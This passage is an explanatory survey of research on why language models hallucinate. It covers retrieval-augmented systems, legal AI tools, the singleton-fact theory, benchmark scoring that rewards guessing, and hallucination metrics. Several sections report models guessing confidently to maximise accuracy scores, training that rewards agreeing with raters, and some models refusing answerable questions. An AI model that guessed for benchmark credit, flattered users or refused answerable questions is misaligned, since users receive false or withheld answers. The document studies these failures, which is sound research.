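A page can be relevant to a question without answering it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN answers the question, while one that only explains what a 404 error means is on topic but no help.

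*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. The answer does not have to be true. A joke post about glue is sufficient context for a question about sliding cheese, so checking for sufficiency cannot detect a bad source. The check distinguishes questions the model could have answered using its documents from those where it should have abstained or used other knowledge.

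Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult examples, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels. They then used the model to sort questions from three standard test sets. In one set, which requires combining several facts, the supplied text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Another model marked each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention.

Retrieval improved overall performance but made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. The smaller model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient documents. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence.

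The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Many of these answers came from knowledge learned in training. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or combined a fragment of the retrieved text with something the model partly knew. Making a system abstain whenever its documents were insufficient would therefore prevent many correct answers. Errors also remained when the context was sufficient, so better retrieval alone would not eliminate them. However, the study counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including some that accurately repeated a mistaken source.

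*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) finds the same weakness in other models, along with a partial remedy. The researchers tested 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and told each to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 questions the documents could not answer. Some also refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered.

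Instructions worked much better in Mohammadi's pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026). He wrote three-part questions on subjects such as university admissions and supplied material that covered only some of the parts. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a claim about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B made one about 90%. When he added a sentence telling them to use only the material and to point out any gaps, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Some of these claims may have been true and learned in training, so they may not all be hallucinations in the sense used here.

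Model size doesn't easily explain the difference between the two results, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model. The results may differ because Mohammadi's short packages omit a topic, whereas retrieved passages can look as though they contain the answer. His pilot also has only 30 cases, all written by one author. Mohammadi cites a related experiment, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which replaced the answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one and mixed that passage with four unhelpful ones. Telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing, but failed when it was misleading.

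The remaining problem in Mohammadi's pilot was exaggeration. Answers turned material stating that many job sites prohibit bots into a flat "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement of 6.5. Even with the instruction, a stronger grading model found an added or strengthened claim in 17% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. Each of these answers had a real source but went slightly beyond it. The rates are rough because Mohammadi's judgements of these cases often differed from those of the grading models.

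### When a document contradicts the model's training

A retrieved page may also conflict with something the model learned. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

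The models followed a false source less often when the conversation already contained their own answer. Even then, when a "new source" contradicted that answer, Claude followed the source 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. False sources were also less effective on well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false claim on 84.6% of the least popular subjects and 53.8% of the most popular. A false page is therefore most dangerous on obscure subjects, which are also the ones users have most reason to search for.

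Telling a model to ignore a document does not reliably work either. Sun and colleagues identified each model's own answers to questions, then wrote passages that contradicted those answers plausibly or absurdly. If a model's answer was that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to disregard the passage and answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its own answer, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly.

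The reverse also happened, with the model answering from memory instead of the document. GPT-5.2, told to rely only on the passage, scored about 31 points lower when the passage was absurd than when it matched the model's memory. Like the answer "Paris" to the document about Olympics on Mars, this is neither a hallucination nor a retrieval error. It is still a serious fault for a company that has built a chatbot on its current price list, because the chatbot may give last year's price.

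### Commercial legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues' study, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, tested products whose makers had advertised retrieval as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and publicly registered them before testing. In spring 2024, they put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They graded the answers by hand, and a second evaluator agreed with their grades on 85.4% of a sample.

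In one study, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw on a third. The study counted any response that contained a false statement or a citation that did not support the point, including a response that accurately reported a case from the wrong jurisdiction. These rates therefore include retrieval errors. The researchers chose this definition to judge each product as a lawyer experiences it, with search and writing together.

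They also estimated the causes by comparing each bad answer with the documents the tool listed. The figures below are shares of each tool's hallucinated responses, and one response can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not legally apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
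| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI more often failed by retrieving the wrong documents, while Westlaw more often retrieved useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated term. A single hallucination rate does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. These are only the likely causes, because the tools list their documents but do not show which passages reached the model, so outsiders could not fully carry out the fixed-documents test.

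The figures are also old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that both companies have since released new products. Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed a lower rate. The LLRX article also discusses *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool, although the authorities cited were real. One case does not establish an error rate, but it shows that a link to a real source does not guarantee that the quotations attributed to it are accurate.

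*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives newer figures for research systems, based on tests of two retrievers combined with four language models. The tests used 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The best combination, GPT-5 with a keyword search, produced at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 8.3% of its civil-code answers and 20.1% of its data-protection answers. The worst combinations, both with the small model Llama 3 8B, did so in 45.8% and 48.3%.

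The amount of unsupported material again changed with the retriever. On data protection, GPT-5's rate of unsupported material rose from 20.1% to 36.2% when a retriever that matches meanings replaced the keyword search. But the same change lowered another model's rate, Mixtral's, from 41.1% to 13.7% on the civil code. These results support Butler and Butler's finding that retrieval affects hallucination, but they don't support a general ranking of retrievers.

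Das and colleagues also report a stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts. GPT-5's figure falls from 36.2% to 5.3% on this count, which would mean that most of its faulty claims added to the evidence rather than contradicting it. For several systems on the civil code, though, the strict figure is higher than the broad one. That could not happen if both counts compared the claims with the same text, so the difference between them is hard to interpret.

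### Does the distinction matter to a reader?

Bad advice does the same harm to someone who follows it whether it came from a joke post or the model made it up. Magesh and colleagues' broad definition reflects this, and it makes sense to count all of a product's misleading answers together when deciding how far to trust it.

Readers need different checks to catch hallucinations and retrieval errors. Opening the cited case would expose the false account of the Second Life ruling, and searching it for a quotation would show whether the quotation was invented. Opening the Reddit post would only confirm that it recommends glue. Catching the error in the glue advice takes an independent source, and a copy of the Reddit user's joke on another website would not count. Checking that a cited case exists catches invented cases but would not flag *Luther v. Locke*, which is a real case.

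Checking a fact independently can catch both hallucinations and retrieval errors, but it takes longer than following a link, and readers who have followed the link may think they have already checked the fact. The two failures also need different repairs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assigns retrieval failures to whoever maintains the documents and the search, and generation failures to whoever maintains the model and its instructions. If a company buys a better model to fix an outdated document collection, the summaries will be more fluent but the information will still be outdated.

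### When the model chooses what to read

Hallucinations and retrieval errors are easiest to tell apart when a separate search engine picks the documents and the model only writes. In an agent, the model also writes the queries and decides which results to open, so it can cause retrieval errors itself. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) finds that missing evidence explains most errors in five of six agents, and attributes the missing evidence more to the agents' queries than to the search engine.

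*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) classifies even badly formed queries as a type of hallucination, because it groups together all the faults that the model introduces. This grouping is useful to a developer who can retrain the model. Under the definition used here, a bad query is still a retrieval error because it is not a claim presented to the reader as fact. One failure can still lead to the other. For example, a model that searches for a court case it has invented may retrieve a real case with a similar name and then describe it as the one it was looking for.

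An agent may also find only two of the three pages it needs and guess the rest. *Diagnosing Search Behavior* reports this pattern in 43.2% of the cases where gpt-oss-120b had found evidence but still answered wrongly. Counting these cases as failures to use evidence understates the role of retrieval. Some systems try to avoid the problem by searching until they have enough context, such as the one Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*. However, the text they find can still be false.

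When several agents share the work, it is also unclear which documents to hold fixed. A final report may follow exactly from another agent's mistaken summary, so the investigator has to check the original pages. The agent writing the report may never learn that a search failed. In *Lost in Delegation*, a single agent that was denied access to a page answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% or less when one agent delegated the searching to another.

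## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

The most developed explanation of hallucination comes from Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. First, pre-training teaches a model to imitate written text, which is full of one-off facts that nobody could infer from other facts. Second, developers judge the finished model with tests on which a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know". Theorems about base models support the first part of the explanation, and a short calculation about test scores supports the second.

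### Facts that appear only once

Pre-training optimises a language model to predict text, but a chatbot uses that model to compose it. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* with a post reporting that a woman named Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a program that composes whole posts of this kind will almost always write falsehoods, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

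Facts like what Wilkins ate for lunch are arbitrary, meaning the rest of the training text does not settle whether they are true. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on systematic ones.

The proof uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught. Similarly, the share of training statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text estimates the probability that the next statement of that kind will contain a fact absent from training. This probability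 is called the missing mass.

A calibrated model reproduces this proportion. Calibration here means that facts the model generates with a given probability appear in real text about that often, on average, rather than that the model is as sure of an answer as it should be. If 20% of real statements about birthdays give dates missing from the training text, about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements will also give dates missing from that text. The model cannot distinguish true dates from false ones in this group, and far more of the possible dates are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

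The simplest version of the bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training text:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear exactly once, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The miscalibration term measures how far the model departs from the frequencies in real text. The third term is tiny when there are far more possible false statements than true ones, and the last term allows for error in Turing's estimate.

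The setting deliberately favors the model, since the training text contains no mistakes and the world never changes. The most important assumption is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This does not hold for someone who eats the same lunch every day, and a model could learn that habit and hallucinate less. *Innovation* points out that a weaker form of the bound, which drops part of this assumption, becomes meaningless once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

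Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how one-off facts affect hallucination in simulations where they could control how often each fact appeared. The hallucination rate started near 0% and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of one-off facts. They also tested the effect of miscalibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations.

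### From writing statements to judging them

The first theorem leaves out questions and the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala added both in a 2025 OpenAI preprint with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature*. Both versions relate writing a statement to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

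Take the valid outputs $\mathcal{V}$, the errors $\mathcal{E}$ and the model $\hat{p}$ as before, and let $p$ be the distribution of real text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. Now imagine a test made up of statements, half of them valid ones drawn from $p$ and half of them errors drawn evenly from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as a verdict of "error". Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, for "is it valid", be the share of wrong verdicts. Then the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

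$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The second term is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of errors. The third, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of real text.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong verdict separately. An error that the model accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice that share. When the model rejects valid statements, it gives each one a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so their total is at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. A calibrated model must still give low-probability statements the same total probability as they have in real text, so whatever the valid ones do not receive goes to errors.

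If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model that spreads its probability evenly gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets the valid half of the test entirely wrong, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = 1/2$. The valid outputs are the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364. If real text always gives a date for this person, $\delta$ is zero and the bound is $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

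A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows this because real text mostly does not consist of that reply, so the model's $\delta$ is large. Pre-training pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If $\delta$ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by one constant would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made such a simple improvement already.

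### A million birthdays and a hundred million

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the general bound into a count. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among $N$ training examples, and the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With at least 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

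where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday questions with answers, and 20 million of these are about people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 0.20. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is 0.005. The third is $(6 \times 18.4 + 35)/10{,}000$, or 0.015. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give wrong dates for at least 18% of birthday questions drawn from the same mix. With only a million questions and the same share of singletons, the third term rises to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8%.

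A companion result shows that some calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20.1% in the larger example, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that calibration allows. Kalai and colleagues simplify this to say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, pre-trained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

Adding any number of "I don't know" replies to the training data, or removing every mistake from it, would not solve the problem, because the theorem would still hold. The theorem also helps to explain the confident tone. Kalai and Vempala note that writers seldom begin to state a fact and then add that they have no idea, so a base model that has started a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" will very probably finish it with a date.

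### Errors on facts that appear often

The bound does not predict errors on facts that training text repeats. National capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Invented references are harder to explain. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so most titles should appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala concluded in their first paper that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references.

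The *Nature* version attributes these errors to a poor model instead. A neural network has to encode publication titles in the same parameters as everything else, and it does so less reliably than a database built from the same text. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, show how a model's design can force errors. They predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model would complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" from "out of" alone. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time.

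The preprint also lists mistakes copied from training text, problems too hard for any computer, and questions unlike those in training as causes of error. One such question is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Some models get it wrong, perhaps because the usual version compares lead with something else.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, and it partly does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability $q$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

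$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0 = q,$$

while "I don't know" scores 0. Answering is better whenever $q$ is above zero, even when the model is guessing among 365 dates. Search does not remove the incentive, because a model whose search fails still gains by guessing.

The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

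Developers use such scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so a method that reduces hallucination but lowers accuracy can seem to make a model worse. The calculation shows the direction of this pressure but not its strength. Training from human ratings adds another pressure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews research on this training and notes that raters prefer responses that agree with them.

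### Scoring with a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model what a mistake costs. The instructions would ask it to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error. The expected score from answering becomes

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The preprint misprints it as 2.)

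| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. The proposal is new in that it states the penalty within each question and changes the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. Setting $t = 0$ restores ordinary grading, with an instruction to make a best guess.

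### Tests of the proposal in 2026

Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA and found the same pattern as in OpenAI's 2025 figures. With no scoring instructions, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and o4-mini on 2.6%, and o4-mini had the higher accuracy, 20.6% against 16.0%. When the researchers added a sentence telling both models that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

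In February 2026, the researchers tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary grading, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% and Grok's from 49% to 36%.

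Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring in each question, and the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. The gain at zero penalty is less impressive because the system never abstained in that case and only picked the better of the two answers. The safeguard also helped under a one-point penalty that the models had not been told about. Stating the penalty made most models abstain more as it increased, but still too little, since all four scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of 3 and 9.

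These experiments changed the instructions but not the models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on the proposed scoring. Other researchers had tried this earlier and failed. Their model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated.

He and colleagues trace the failure to a step in GRPO, a common training method. The method samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This can remove a larger penalty for wrong answers before the model learns from it. If a group has four right answers and four wrong ones, a threshold of 0.5 gives rewards of 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1. A threshold of 0.9 gives rewards of 1 and −9,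 with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the adjusted rewards are again 1 and −1.

The researchers removed the division and scaled the rewards to stop the largest penalties from dominating training. They tested the result on eight benchmarks with a small model, Qwen3-4B. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is good evidence that one model can learn to adjust its caution on request, though its accuracy under the strictest prompt was still nine points below the required 90%.

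Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users seldom state a confidence threshold. A chatbot trained this way would still need a default for when they don't, and a default that suits trivia is too lax for a question about a lift's weight limit.

### How a model recognises a name

A model can abstain at the right moments only if it has some internal signal that it lacks a fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal for names in *Do I Know This Entity?* They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, each of which tends to respond to one kind of thing. The activity of some components depended on whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing.

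The researchers then artificially strengthened these components while the model ran. They could make it refuse to answer questions about names it knew, or invent details about unknown names when it would otherwise have refused. This shows that the signal helps cause the behaviour. The components came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training had apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

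Anthropic's 2025 studies of the circuits inside its Claude models suggest how the signal misfires. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) summarises the account, in which a model abstains by default and recognising a name suppresses that default. A hallucination can then occur when the model recognises the name but lacks the requested fact. This could explain the invented dissertation titles, since Adam Kalai's name appears on many papers but the title of his thesis appears in few places. A completely obscure name would be safer, because the model would not recognise it and would still abstain.

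*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* looked in a small model for an internal signal that marks invented answers. Among 32,768 components, it found one that helps produce "As", the opening word of a refusal, presumably from phrases such as "As an AI". It found no such component for wrong answers. The components most associated with wrong answers tracked the topic or phrasing of the question. Made-up answers may therefore have no common internal mark that distinguishes them from real ones.

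*HalluSAE* (2026) reports more encouraging results, finding components tied to particular mistakes, such as confusing two entities or shifting a number. Both findings can be right, since several specialised signals could exist without a general one. Developers might use these signals to detect errors, but a person reading the answer does not see them.

### Hedges and stated confidence

An answer's wording is a weak guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of the time) than when they were right (11.1%). But 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

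Vague questions made this worse. Only 27 of 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context included the model's assumptions or mentioned that something was missing. In November 2025, for example, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the abbreviation came from.

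Evidence is mixed on whether models report lower confidence when they are wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tested four families of openly available models and found that they reported higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), confidence was usually somewhat lower for wrong answers, but often still high. The results may differ because of the models or the questions. High reported confidence is not a good reason to skip checking an answer.

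### Does reasoning make models abstain more?

Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Standard training for this rewards a correct final answer and gives no credit for anything else. This creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise in benchmarks, so one might expect reasoning models to decline to answer less often.

The evidence does not show that reasoning training consistently makes models more or less likely to abstain from answering. Of two reasoning models tested on SimpleQA, o4-mini abstained on 2.6% of questions and GPT-5-mini on 63.2%, so reasoning training is compatible with both rare and frequent abstention. The two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. OpenAI has stated that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning,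 but fewer hallucinations can come from better answers as well as from more abstention.

Reasoning has a clearer effect on errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on choosing between two candidates and checked separately whether it knew the relevant fact about each. When it knew both facts, its error rate was 18.99% at a low reasoning setting and 2.62% at a high one. When it knew only one, the rate fell from 39.88% to 27.72%. When it knew neither, it made nine errors at each setting, out of 25 questions at low and 16 at high, too few to compare. Longer reasoning helped most when the model already knew the facts and needed to use them correctly. These figures compare settings of one trained model, so they do not measure how reasoning training affected abstention.

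### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers have argued that no language model can be free of hallucination. The best-known proof, by Xu and colleagues in 2024, treats both the model and the truth as computable functions. It shows that for any model there is some possible world in which the model gives infinitely many wrong answers.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that this proof counts every error as a hallucination, and that a model could avoid many of the supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". The paper still considers hallucination inevitable in an open world, where a model must generalise from limited experience to situations unlike its training. It accepts that developers can largely prevent hallucination when test questions match the training data.

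The 2025 preprint gives a simple counterexample to the claim that all systems must hallucinate. A system could use a database of questions with known answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would correctly give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against taking their first theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it by giving up calibration.

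The counterexample is also nearly useless as an assistant. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) separates the proof that systems that must always answer cannot avoid hallucination from the trade-off that remains when they may abstain. A system that abstains on everything never hallucinates, so what matters is how many questions it can answer while guaranteeing that it makes no mistakes. The preprint cites related theorems that show a similar conflict in open-ended writing. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

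It is therefore reasonable to call hallucination inevitable in a system that must answer every question, but wrong to call it inevitable in one that may decline. Commercial assistants fall somewhere between the two. Without scoring instructions, GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions but still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

### The objection from architecture

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the second half of OpenAI's explanation. It argues that a language model has access only to patterns in text, not to the world, and so cannot detect when it lacks grounds for a statement. On this view, the model is not "choosing to guess", and better benchmarks might change its surface behaviour but would not remove the cause, which lies in its architecture.

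Models seem able to detect some of their missing knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues found an internal signal that roughly indicates whether a model lacks knowledge about a name, and showed that it affects refusals. In the training results from He and colleagues, the model became more accurate as it abstained more, which suggests that it could tell strong answers from weak ones.

The objection is stronger as a claim about limits. A model may recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about that person, and no scoring rule can give it a birthday that is missing from its training text. Rewards can teach a model to use the evidence it has that it doesn't know something, but that evidence is incomplete. Kalai and colleagues' first theorem does not depend on the architecture, so a different design would not remove the pressure toward error that comes from facts that appear only once in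 the pre-training text.

The emphasis on public benchmarks also deserves some scepticism because three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Outside organisations write many of the tests, but developers decide what to reward in training and which models to release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy was 4.6 points lower than o4-mini's in the SimpleQA comparison. Benchmarks may discourage developers from releasing a lower-scoring model, but they do not prevent it.

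## How often generated answers are wrong

An error rate depends on how often the model declines to answer as well as on what it knows, as the SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini showed. It also depends on which questions the researchers chose, what they divided the errors by, and whether the model could search.

### Specialist questions without search

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that scores AI models on knowledge and caution together. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded the ambiguous ones. The questions were meant to be ones that only an expert in the field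 could answer, and the researchers tried them on models from many leading labs to make sure they were hard enough. One question was which Privy Council case decided in 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law.

The models answer without consulting any sources. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades the answers against a key. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The key gives 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it cannot be certain without checking a table, the question counts as not attempted.

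If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model abstains on $a$ questions, its net score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

A right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, so a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives this penalty for a confidence threshold of 50%. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

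Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in 2025, and only three scored above zero, the score a model would get for declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Artificial Analysis introduced the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), in October. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, which lowered most models' scores. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.2 still leads with a net score of 67 at its highest reasoning setting, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The questions have become harder, so they cannot explain the rise from 4.8 to 67.

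The evidence suggests that models did not improve by memorising the test's public questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

### Three rates from the same answers

The two published figures for Fable 5.2 are enough to work out how often it was wrong. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. The remaining 9% were partly correct answers and abstentions. Those 12 wrong answers in every 100 questions give three different rates:

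- Of all the questions, 12% got a wrong answer.
- Of the answers graded right or wrong, 12 out of 91 were wrong, or 13%.
- Of the questions the model did not get right, 12 out of 21 got a wrong answer, or 57%.

Artificial Analysis uses the last of these as its "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true figure for Fable 5.2 could be between about 51% and 63%.

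The same arithmetic matches the more detailed results for two earlier models on the older set of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the remaining 32.8%, or 23.8% of all questions, for a net score of 43.4. Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which also gives 43.4, and Artificial Analysis describes the two scores as level. Fable 5.1's share of right answers was about 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable 5's, and so was its share of wrong answers.

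Models can rank in opposite orders depending on which rate is used. The table adds two models from the 2025 tests. Its middle columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

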